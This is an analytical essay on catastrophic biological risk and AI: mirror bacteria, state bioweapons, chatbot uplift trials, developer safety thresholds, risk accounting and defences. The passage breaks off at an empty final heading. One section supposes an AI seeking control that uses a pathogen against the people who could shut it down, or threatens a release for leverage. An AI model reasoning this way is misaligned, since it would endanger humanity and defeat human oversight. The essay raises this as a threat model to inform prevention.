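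The danger posed by mirror bacteria is still disputed. *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology* considers a global catastrophe unlikely by default, in part because new risks usually look smaller after further study. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that the bacteria would start with a metabolic disadvantage, because fewer nutrients would suit them. Snyder-Beattie adds that they could not exchange genes with ordinary bacteria and so would adapt more slowly. British scientific advisers have also suggested that their reversed structure might make it harder for them to infect normal cells, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report. Nobody can settle the question by experiment without making the organism. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance that a release would be catastrophic at more than 10% but not more than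 80%.

There is much more agreement about what to do. Several of the scientists who once wanted to build mirror bacteria now lead the effort to prevent it. *Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024) announced meetings for 2025 in France, Britain and Singapore to examine the findings. KZ24 reports that in 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board warned that mirror life could have catastrophic consequences, and the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone from creating it. RBC-Ukraine's *Дзеркальне життя* reports that a US government document on high-risk research now mentions mirror organisms. Scientists still disagree about how close research should come to making a complete organism, because some mirror molecules could make useful drugs while others would be a step towards a working bacterium.

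Snyder-Beattie thinks this change of mind among scientists cut the risk of a release over the next 50 years by a factor of two to four. That would lower his earlier 1–2% chance of extinction from mirror bacteria to 0.25–1%, so the 0.25% he mentioned is at the low end. If every catastrophic release caused extinction, 0.25% would imply a chance of release between about 0.3% and 2.5%. The chance would be higher if some left survivors. Cost is still an obstacle for terrorists. Some scientists estimate that making a mirror bacterium would cost about $500 million, while Aum Shinrikyo's chemical and biological programme had about $3 million a year.

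### Direct and indirect routes

Snyder-Beattie now thinks that biological threats, even exotic ones, are unlikely to cause extinction directly, through a disease that kills everyone (as mirror bacteria might). He explains this at the start of a series of posts that continues in *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*. He believes that most existential biological risk is indirect, though he finds it hard to be confident. In the indirect routes, a pandemic kills so many people that the survivors cannot rebuild industrial civilisation, or an AI system uses biological weapons to help it seize power.

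He changed his view partly because he now thinks existing respirators and good air filters could protect a household in a world with mirror bacteria. He used to think survival there might require something like spacesuits and airlocks. This leaves open whether enough people could have respirators and filters to keep a society running.

This brings him closer to the sceptics than his 1–3% estimate suggests. He and Fodor agree that a disease is unlikely to kill everyone by itself. They disagree about whether survivors could recover and whether a pandemic might be only one part of a larger attack. Fodor's five conditions mostly concern whether a disease could kill everyone directly, so they have little bearing on either question.

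Snyder-Beattie also divides biological threats by whether they would harm human bodies, agriculture, or the habitability of the planet. He puts more than 95% of existential biological risk in the first group, less than 5% in the second and less than 1% in the third. A threat can belong to more than one group, as mirror bacteria would if they infected both people and crops.

Snyder-Beattie gives several reasons for the low figure for agriculture. Crop diseases tend to spread slowly, the world grows many different crops, and scientists can engineer resistant plants but not resistant people. His colleague Adin Richards wrote a 132-page report on resilience to attacks on agriculture. Snyder-Beattie also says people could already make enough food from natural gas to keep hundreds of millions alive even if all crops vanished at once. In a world of eight billion, that would still mean mass starvation,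 so the argument is much weaker against an enormous death toll than against extinction. As for habitability, if all photosynthesis stopped tomorrow, the atmosphere would still hold more than 1,000 years' worth of oxygen.

The 95% figure is a judgement, but the reasons for ranking human bodies first are fairly good. The ranking also helps in choosing defences. Pathogens that attack people are too varied to list in advance, but all of them have to get into the body, and Snyder-Beattie thinks the air is the hardest route to block. He therefore prefers physical barriers that work against any pathogen over a separate vaccine for each one.

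### The Soviet programme and the problem of blowback

Fodor's third condition requires someone to want such a weapon. Many people argue that no state would, because a contagious disease would spread back to its own population. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that he finds this argument strong, but he offers the Soviet Union as a partial counterexample. It spent perhaps as much as 1% of its defence budget on biological weapons and invested heavily in smallpox, which is very contagious. He thinks Soviet planners saw the weapons partly as a way to strike back after a nuclear attack, when the risk to their own population would matter less. He also thinks such programmes develop bureaucratic interests of their own and can drift from any sensible military purpose.

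Western governments once took too much comfort from the idea that biological weapons were impractical. Davis (1999) writes in *Nuclear blindness* that when President Nixon renounced the weapons in 1969, he left the impression that they were uncontrollable and that the American programme had failed to produce usable ones, although it had succeeded. Governments then closed intelligence desks and cut budgets. In 1979, the year of an anthrax release in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, a senior British official still called the threat nebulous.

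The Soviet case disproves the claim that no state would build a contagious weapon, but a smallpox vaccine already existed, so the case does not show that a state would build a weapon its own people had no defence against. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state programme had tried to make a weapon that could threaten humanity's existence, though, like Ord, they thought deterrence could give a state a reason to try.

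Fodor doubts that a pathogen would work as a deterrent. A state can prove that it has nuclear weapons by testing one, but it might have to reveal enough about a uniquely deadly pathogen to prove it exists that others could develop countermeasures. Snyder-Beattie makes a similar point about mirror bacteria, which would be hard to test and would threaten the leaders who ordered them. These problems make a deliberate doomsday weapon less likely, but states do not always act on good strategic reasoning, as the Soviet investment in smallpox suggests.

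A state's weapon can also escape without being used. The anthrax at Sverdlovsk drifted over the city. In another accident, smallpox from a test over the sea reached a fishing boat, and the authorities had to quarantine and vaccinate people when the boat returned to port. They contained that outbreak with an existing vaccine, which might not be possible with a newly engineered disease. The US State Department believes that Russia and North Korea both have active offensive programmes today.

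## How AI changes biological risk, and where that risk is counted

An engineered pandemic requires both the ability and the desire to make the pathogen, and AI could make that ability more common in three ways. Chatbots can advise people who are trying to make a weapon. Specialised AI tools can design biological sequences that don't exist in nature. An AI system could also plan and carry out an attack without any human attacker. Most of the evidence so far is about advice.

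### Advice from chatbots

People who doubt that amateurs could make biological weapons often point to tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists pick up in the lab and struggle to write down. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how much of this knowledge language models have. It has 322 multiple-choice questions developed with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*.

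Moulange described the test to 80,000 Hours. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, often with a photograph, and asks why. There may be ten possible answers, several of them right, and anyone who selects a wrong answer or misses a right one scores nothing. Virologists who answered only questions in their own specialities scored 22%, and the best teams of virologists scored about 40%. OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, scored about 45%. Moulange thinks this refutes the claim that tacit knowledge will always be a barrier. That seems right for tacit knowledge that people can put into words. But the test supplies the question and the possible answers, while a beginner in a laboratory first has to notice that something is wrong and know what to ask.

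Researchers have therefore tried to measure uplift, which is how much using AI increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found large uplift on computer-based tasks. Novices with language models did better than experts and better than novices with only the internet.

The results in a real laboratory were very different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in summer 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that used a harmless stand-in to model how a scientist would make a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading models from Anthropic,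 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

We can conclude very little from a difference of one person. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a fivefold improvement from those models, but weak evidence about a doubling.

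Some of the smaller results favoured AI. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, and 69% of its members grew human cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

The study's conditions differed from those of a real attack. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, and it tested the tasks separately, so even someone who finished them all might not have managed a complete project. But a determined attacker could spend much longer than eight weeks, and the models have since improved.

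Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) suggest in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that bad advice explains part of the result. They report a reanalysis by RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that helped create the virology test. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with getting one computer-based planning step right. Using the participants' notebooks, the new team found that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Twelve people finished that task, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). People who planned well may also have been better at lab work, so 41% is probably an overestimate. But the team also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes, which makes the trial less reassuring about current systems.

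Nobody has published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. The original took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A leading set of written biology test questions cost a comparable amount, so money is probably not the main obstacle to repeating the trial.

### From laboratory skill to epidemics

No experiment can test whether better laboratory skills lead to more epidemics, so the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts. For its paper *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants did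 not expect that until after 2030, but o3 had already done it by April 2025.

A later survey suggests that the risk may not have risen to 1.5% a year. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters about the laboratory trial after o3 had matched the virologists. Their median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. They were a different group, and their definition also included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Some may not have known about o3's score; Moulange often meets biosecurity experts who have never heard of the test. Others may have given a test score less weight than the first group did.

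The forecasters overestimated the effect of AI in the trial. Their median forecasts were a 12% success rate without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the least accurate, expecting 30% and 40%. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The Institute also asked the forecasters what a future trial would have to find to change their minds. If 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median forecast for an outbreak would be 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would thus roughly double the risk, presumably because an attacker must still want to act, obtain materials and avoid being caught. The forecasters expected 7% of novices to succeed with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, given how quickly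 models passed the earlier test.

### The developers' thresholds

AI developers test their models for dangerous biological abilities before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two thresholds the company uses. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. CB-2 is probably more relevant to existential risk, because a known pathogen is more likely to have an existing vaccine or treatment.

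In September 2026, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Three weeks later, it reached the same judgement about Claude Opus 5.5 in that model's *System Card* (2026). Opus 5.5 still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1.

Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, also fell short of CB-2. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes its test results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams of experts used the model on two demanding scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. In the first, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without it, as did 14 of 16 in the second. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without a model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out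 of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new an idea was and which technical details mattered. Mythos 5.2 appears to save experts much time but not to supply the judgement that CB-2 requires.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants Anthropic to say what result would have crossed the threshold. This is a fair complaint, because without a stated limit, a series of small improvements could cross the threshold unnoticed. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, raised the issue of the company's dependence on tests that need a lot of human labour. As far as it knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026.

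*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer reveal much about what new models can do. The models' recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think matter for real risks.

OpenAI has started to test abilities closer to original research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one evaluation in which a model must predict whether experiments will support particular hypotheses. OpenAI used 21 results that seven academics had not yet published, so the model could not have read the answers. In another evaluation, the model must invent methods for computational biology, which are graded on accuracy and novelty.

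### Why attacks are rare, and whom AI helps most

Since the 1980s there has been only one fatal bioterrorist attack, the anthrax letters of 2001. Olvera attributes this partly to the difficulty of such attacks and partly to germs being bad weapons. An attacker cannot time or aim a contagious virus, and vaccinating their own side would reveal the plan. Bombs, guns, chemical weapons and cyberattacks are cheaper, faster and more predictable. AI makes several of those easier too, so Olvera thinks AI has not yet changed which weapon a rational attacker would choose.

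This explains well why people with limited aims avoid biological weapons. It is less reassuring about someone who wants to kill as many people as possible, because a pandemic could kill more people than any bomb. Jeff Kaufman, in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*, accepts that the deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group killed only five people. He still thinks a future one could kill everyone, because technology keeps reducing the knowledge, talent, motivation and resources required, which would make attacks possible for people who could not have carried them out in the past.

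Olvera consulted two experts who estimated how many people could already misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND put the number at 6,000 to 10,000 in American universities. Michael Montague first estimated about 1,000, then lowered this to between 40 and 70 because one late stage of the work is so difficult. They disagreed about that stage and about whether colleagues would notice someone working at night.

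Sharkey started with 20,000 to 30,000 people who had the technical skills and equipment, and assumed that only about a third would work out the approach on their own. A chatbot that explained it to the rest would triple his estimate. Montague's estimate depends partly on long, unsupervised access to a laboratory, which a chatbot cannot provide.

The laboratory barrier may be weaker than the practitioners suggest. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, separate routine skills from expert judgement. They say a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and a complete procedure in weeks to months, but that learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a serious barrier but argue that the simplest forms of misuse don't require it. Hong's trial gives them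 some support, since more than half of the novices without AI grew cells, far more than the researchers had expected.

This suggests that AI may help people with some training more than it helps complete beginners. A trained biologist can ask precise questions, recognise wrong answers and put correct ones into practice. Hong and colleagues suggest that a lack of these skills is one reason their novices gained so little. For growing cells, the one task where they could check, they found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI, but almost everyone in the trial was a beginner. The argument is plausible, but there seems to be no similar laboratory trial with trained biologists to test it.

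Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and international security at King's College London, says AI amplifies existing expertise in organisations that have the necessary laboratories and staff. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian news report based on a Guardian article, says experts consider such organisations the more immediate risk. It also mentions a suspected poison plot in India in which people had consulted chatbots, though it is unclear whether the answers helped them.

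Anthropic has also reported possible misuse by trained users. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that between December and August the company stopped five possible attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more capable. Legitimate laboratories also do such experiments, and Anthropic said intent is hard to determine. It took the cases as evidence that states of concern are associated with serious research and regularly get around its controls, not that an attack is imminent.

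Other specialists worry more about AI helping beginners. In a survey of more than 100 national security experts that Bettelheim and Owens cite, 70% thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk that someone will develop a bioweapon, or will start to do so within two or three years. They thought the main threat was that AI would make bioweapons easier for less-skilled groups and states to develop. The two views are compatible, because AI could help trained people first and beginners later.

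### Design tools and AI agents

Design tools could make worse pathogens possible, whereas chatbots mainly help people make known ones. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used genome models called Evo to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that 16 of the designs worked. Moulange said the most unusual differed by about 7% from anything known in nature, and that some worked better than the best natural ones. The result shows that AI can write a working viral genome, but not that anyone could design a human pandemic, because these viruses are small and do not infect people.

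Moulange also worried about a Microsoft study in which researchers used AI to redesign a known toxin. They never made the new versions, but software predicted that some would still work, and the checks that DNA companies run on orders failed to catch them. A toxin cannot spread from person to person, and disguising a whole virus would be much harder.

Chatbot developers can refuse requests and monitor users, but many biological tools have no such controls. Bettelheim and Owens report that university researchers have warned that developers often release new biological models without basic safety checks. These tools are hard to use, which probably offers some protection for now, but language models could weaken that protection by operating the tools for people. According to SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can use protein-design tools effectively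 but not consistently.

The same agents could eventually act without any human attacker. In one of OpenAI's tests, according to Turner, GPT-6.2 had to carry out simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms by itself. In a real laboratory, it would still need people or robots to do the physical work. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a biological weapons project, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen.

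An AI system that wanted to take control from humans might have a reason to use such a weapon. Blowback, which discourages states, would be much less of a problem because the AI could not catch the disease. It could kill or weaken the people who might shut it down, or threaten a release to extract concessions. But the AI would also need electricity, chips and repairs, which people provide for now. A pandemic that stopped them working might disable the AI too, so killing most of humanity makes more sense once robots can do that work. Hacking or persuasion might also be easier ways to take control.

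### Who would cause the catastrophe

In the second part of his series, Snyder-Beattie divides biological risk by actor. He considers catastrophes that kill a substantial fraction of humanity, and at first leaves out AI systems acting on their own. He attributes about 80% of the risk (range 65–95%) to terrorists and other non-state actors, 15% (5–25%) to state weapons programmes and 5% (1–10%) to accidents by well-meaning scientists. He says these figures rest on intuition and rules of thumb.

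He gives accidents a small share because he thinks making a doomsday pathogen would usually take deliberate effort. The only exception he knows of is mirror bacteria, a well-intentioned project that could have caused a catastrophe without any malice. He thinks more than 80% of the risk from states comes from accidental or unauthorised release, which leaves less than 3% of the total risk for deliberate state attacks. As a counterargument to his own view, he notes that a state that used such a weapon might well use nuclear weapons too, and that existential risk may be highest when several catastrophes happen at once.

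The 80% for non-state actors is mostly a forecast. Past bioterrorism has been rare and weak, which Snyder-Beattie attributes mainly to limited technology. He thinks many people would want to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available, and he expects AI to help them. Olvera's practitioners would dispute that so many would want to, since they think most attackers would still prefer other weapons. Anthropic's cases don't settle the matter, because state-linked researchers may be the most capable users today but not the most likely to release a pathogen.

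If Snyder-Beattie is right, prevention should focus on attackers with few resources. He favours better safeguards on AI models, screening of DNA orders, and more government effort to find and stop terrorists. He thinks these measures are also easier to achieve than, for example, a system for verifying that states obey the Biological Weapons Convention.

Snyder-Beattie says AI systems acting for themselves might come to dominate all three human categories. He gives no figure, but Cotra's ranges show that this could happen even if only a small share of AI takeovers involved a pathogen. Suppose AI poses a 25% existential risk, all of it from takeover, and human-caused biological catastrophes pose a 2% risk, divided as Snyder-Beattie suggests. Non-state actors then account for 1.6 percentage points. AI would be the largest single source of biological catastrophe if it used a pathogen in more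 than 6.4% of takeovers. At 8%, it would match all the human sources combined, and the non-state share would fall from 80% to 40%. Someone who thinks takeover is very unlikely can largely ignore this, because if the risk of takeover were 1%, AI would add less biological risk than the human sources combined even if every takeover involved a pathogen.

### The accounting problem

People who compare AI risk with biological risk have to decide which risk to count a pandemic under if AI helped to cause it. Suppose again that AI risk is 25% and biological risk is 2%, and that half of the biological risk comes from people who use AI to make a pathogen. Suppose also that an AI uses a pathogen in a tenth of takeovers. If the catastrophes don't overlap, the total risk is 27%, whichever risk each one is counted under.

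| Way of counting | AI | Biology | AI-to-biology ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human attacks and accidents count as biology | 25% | 2% | 12.5 |
| AI-assisted misuse counts as AI | 26% | 1% | 26 |
| AI-assisted misuse counts as both | 26% | 2% | 13 |
| AI-assisted misuse and takeovers that use a pathogen both count as both | 26% | 4.5% | 5.8 |

Moving one percentage point from biology to AI hardly changes the AI figure but halves the biology figure, so the ratio of AI risk to biological risk doubles. The last two rows add up to more than 27% because they count some catastrophes twice. This double counting is harmless when estimating how much risk each field could affect, but it means that adding the columns overstates the total risk.

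Researchers often don't say which method they used for their published estimates, which makes this harder. Cotra guessed that her biological figure included AI-assisted misuse but not AI takeover, as in the first row. Aird noted that Ord's figure for unaligned AI may or may not include misuse. If an AI estimate already includes AI-assisted attacks, moving them into it from a biological estimate would count them twice.

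"AI-assisted" can also mean either that the attacker used AI or that the attack would not have happened without it. As AI becomes a normal part of research, nearly every attacker will use it, so the first meaning could eventually count almost all deliberate biological risk as AI risk. The second meaning is more useful for setting priorities because it identifies the risk that better AI safeguards could prevent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey, experts put the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, compared with a baseline of 0.3%. AI would therefore be responsible for about three quarters of the risk in that scenario. These epidemics are much smaller than an existential catastrophe, but the result suggests that an AI share of one half is not unreasonably high.

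Counting some pandemic risk under AI instead of biology doesn't change what a project achieves. Suppose a stockpile of respirators would remove 1% of the risk from human-caused pandemics, whether or not the attackers used AI. If that risk is 2%, the stockpile removes 0.02 percentage points. Someone who counted half of the risk under AI and judged the stockpile only by the half left under biology would credit it with 0.01 points, half its actual effect. It is safer to estimate each project's effect on every kind of catastrophe and add the effects together.

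The benefit of biosecurity against AI takeover is harder to estimate because an AI that could not use a pathogen might take over another way. In the example, takeovers with pathogens account for 2.5 percentage points of risk. If the same stockpile stopped 1% of these takeovers and the AI never found another way, the stockpile would remove a further 0.025 points, more than it removes from the risk of human-caused pandemics. If the AI succeeded by another route half the time, the extra benefit would fall to about 0.013 points. If the AI had many equally good options, the extra benefit would be close to zero. This argument for biosecurity is therefore strongest for people who expect the first dangerous AI systems to have few ways to take over.

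### Safeguards that serve both fields

In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, says that getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack. Her team's strategy has four layers: limit access to dangerous information, keep attackers from obtaining materials, detect misuse early, and respond and identify the attacker quickly enough to deter others. AI developers control much of the first layer, and biosecurity organisations work mainly on the others.

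Developers try to limit access without stopping useful research. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two forms of the same underlying model. Fable has strong biological safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a test of such safeguards with 542 prompts in three groups: topics that models should restrict, topics for verified researchers, and biology that should be open to everyone. SecureBio found that a model can respond differently to the same prompt on different days, so a good result at launch does not guarantee that safeguards will keep working.

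Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are a larger gap. Guerra's team found that several were quite comparable in ability to the leading models, and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. Controls on physical materials still work when a model's safeguards have been removed, because an attacker needs the same materials whichever model gave the advice. These controls could also obstruct an AI agent that tried to order DNA, so they reduce part of the takeover risk as well. Deterrence is less likely to work on an AI, which may have little reason to fear prosecution.

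In the Institute's first survey, experts thought a combination of safeguards would cut the yearly risk of a large epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine tenths of the increase due to AI. The safeguards included protections against misuse of AI models and a legal duty for DNA companies to screen customers and orders. The estimate also assumed that the leading models would be closed, so it looks optimistic now that capable open-weight models exist. Crediting the whole reduction to both the AI safeguards and screening would count it twice. A donor comparing them needs to know how much each would reduce the risk if the other were already in place.

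## Whether biological risk peaks before or after transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some people who expect it within a few years conclude that biosecurity projects will finish too late to matter. Whether they are right depends on how biological risk changes over time, which a single risk estimate for a century or a lifetime does not show.

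If r₁ is the chance of catastrophe in the first year, r₂ the chance in the second year, and so on, the total risk is

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…

When the yearly risks are small, the total risk over a period is close to their sum. Five years at 0.4% and twenty years at 0.1% both add up to about 2%. But the five-year peak requires defences that people can put in place almost at once, while the twenty-year plateau leaves time for research, training and construction.

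### An example with invented rates

The rates in this example are invented. Suppose the risk of an existential catastrophe from biology is normally 0.1% a year. It rises to 0.4% for the last three years before transformative AI, when AI helps attackers but can't yet help defenders much. It stays at 0.4% for two more years while people build defences, then falls to zero.

Two projects could reduce this risk. The quick one takes two years and then halves the yearly risk, while the slow one takes ten years and then cuts the yearly risk by 90%. According to 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie's team hopes its own plan will at least halve the risk.

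| Percentage points of risk | AI arrives in 3 years | AI arrives in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| From ordinary years | 0 | 1.7 |
| From the five dangerous years | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Removed by the quick project | 0.6 | 1.75 |
| Removed by the slow project | 0 | 2.43 |

The slow project achieves nothing if AI arrives early, but it removes more risk than the quick one if AI arrives late. If these are the only two possible dates, the quick project is the better choice when the chance of the early date is above about 53%. The quick project does not depend on AI arriving soon. It removes almost three times as much risk if AI arrives late as it does if AI arrives early, because it protects people for 20 years instead of three.

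### Why the peak may come first

People who expect AI to make biological risk worse before making it better usually argue that attacks need less manufacturing than defences. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that AI speeds up work with information more than physical production. A pathogen's genetic sequence is a small amount of information, whereas protecting people means making huge numbers of masks and air filters. He worries that a weaker AI helping attackers could therefore outpace a smarter one helping defenders.

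Better medicine might not close the gap in time. Vaccine developers hope to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new disease, but Snyder-Beattie says the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected about 80% of people in China within six weeks. More people might also attempt attacks, since AI could give expert help to those who have the motive but lack the skill, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei warns in an essay quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*

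*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that the risk would rise even if AI systems refused every dangerous request. The post assumes that, without AI, humanity would probably learn how to make an extinction-level pathogen within the next 100 years. If AI produces a century of scientific progress in a decade, a malicious scientist could have the necessary knowledge by 2036 without asking an AI for help.

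Faster science does not necessarily raise the total risk. If each discovery carries a fixed risk, making discoveries ten times as fast multiplies the yearly risk by ten but makes the dangerous period a tenth as long. According to the post, AI scientists might even be safer than human ones for the same amount of research. Speed is dangerous mainly because some defences, such as passing laws and manufacturing equipment, take years however fast the science moves.

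One commenter objects that the post assumes AI will speed up biology but not the means of managing it. The commenter cites Claude Mythos, which is very good at finding security flaws in software. With even a small head start, defenders can fix every flaw it finds. But software is an easy case for defenders, because a fix can reach millions of computers within days. Another commenter, who is very critical of the post's wider argument, also thinks defenders have a lasting advantage in cybersecurity but finds the evidence on biology much less encouraging.

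### Shulman's end state

The best-known account of how biological risk could end is *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* (2020), by the existential-risk researcher Carl Shulman. It describes a world that could immediately contain any new pathogen. Cheap genetic sequencing would detect unfamiliar organisms in individual buildings, for example by testing the water that collects in air-conditioning units. Sealed and filtered buildings would keep them from spreading, and robots would do jobs that people could not do safely.

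Shulman thinks many countries will probably have enough sequencing capacity by 2050. He also cites the Italian town of Vò to show what testing can do. When the town tested everyone for COVID-19, 3% were infected. Ten days later the figure was 0.3%, and it then fell to zero.

Shulman models the buildings on biosafety level 4 laboratories, the strictest standard, which requires pressurised suits, powerful air filters and sterilisation at every entrance. These laboratories cost $700 to $1,200 per square foot, about as much as a home in San Francisco, and he thinks mass production could cut that severalfold. Growing food would be much more expensive, because each person would need thousands of square feet of protected greenhouse. He guesses that some rich countries could manage this with current technology if they had years of warning, but only with an effort on the scale of the Second World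 War.

No country would do that for a speculative threat. But advanced AI and robotics could make the world many times richer, and people might then seal their buildings just to have cleaner air. Shulman also expects spending on defence to rise as biological threats become more serious. That expectation is reasonable if the danger grows visibly, but the extra spending would not help much if the first clear warning were the catastrophe itself.

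He prefers physical barriers to general biotechnology research because the research can also help attackers. If a technology has a 60% chance of doing some amount of good and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit is a fifth of the good it might do. Barriers could also help attackers, since better protective equipment could make weapons research less frightening for the people doing it.

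The long-run level of biological risk matters for priorities because it affects how much time humanity gains by surviving the next few decades. At a constant 0.05% a year, an extinction-level event would occur after 2,000 years on average, so humanity would gain only a few thousand years. If the risk fell almost to zero, civilisation could last for trillions of years, provided nothing else ended it. Shulman thinks that humanity will probably get through the dangerous period, and that there may be no such period if defences improve as fast as threats.

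A long wait for AI would still be risky. On the blog where he published *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* (2020), Shulman also looked at accidents in past weapons programmes. At the historical rate, a large illegal programme working on pandemic weapons would accidentally release one within a few decades. He thinks this has not happened partly because the Soviet programme, by far the largest, worked mostly on diseases that could not cause a pandemic. It apparently tried and failed to create deadlier ones with 1980s biotechnology, but a future programme might succeed.

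### How much protection could come early

Snyder-Beattie shares Shulman's view of the end state. He used to believe that the protection would have to wait for an AI-driven industrial boom, but now that he has more trust in respirators and air filters, he thinks much of that protection could come sooner.

He describes a "window of vulnerability" between when someone can make a catastrophic weapon and when defences can stop it. The window may already be open. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that a crash programme could put the main defences in place in about two and a half years, by early 2028.

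Snyder-Beattie can plan for protection this early partly because he is aiming for less than Shulman. Shulman's defences would run all the time and stop an outbreak before it spread. Snyder-Beattie's are for an emergency, and would keep enough people alive and working until scientists found a treatment or vaccine. These emergency defences could lower the peak in risk, but the risk would not fall close to zero until medicine or permanent protection caught up with the threat. He concedes that they might not be enough if an AI combined biological weapons with cyberattacks or drones, or if an attack followed a nuclear war.

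### The trade-off with AI takeover

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that AI could remove the danger of engineered pathogens only by controlling all scientific research, which would mean that humans had lost control, and that AI would increase the danger until then. The paper is replying to people who argue that developers should build superintelligence quickly because only an aligned superintelligence could save humanity from these pathogens.

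On this view, the period of high biological risk is shortest when AI goes quickly from speeding up research to controlling everything, but people would then have very little time to make the AI safe. Slower development gives them more time for this but leaves them exposed to the risk of biological attacks for longer.

This trade-off is plausible but a weak reason to speed up AI development. In the invented example, getting transformative AI in three years instead of 20 lowers biological risk by 1.7 percentage points. If the existential risk from AI were 25%, waiting would be better if the extra 17 years removed more than about 7% of that risk.

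The claim that only total control could end biological risk is less convincing. Sealed buildings and filtered air work no matter who knows how to make a pathogen, so Shulman's defences would not require an AI to supervise every scientist. Another commenter on the post suggests steering AI towards defence, for example by collecting data and training systems to watch for early signs of an attack. The commenter thinks this could gain a lot of time, though probably not an unlimited amount.

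Early defences also make the trade-off less severe. With the quick project in place, the remaining biological risk in the example is 1.4% if AI arrives in three years and 1.95% if it arrives in 20, so waiting adds 0.55 percentage points of risk instead of 1.7. People who want to slow AI down therefore have an extra reason to support biosecurity.

### Whether short timelines make biosecurity pointless

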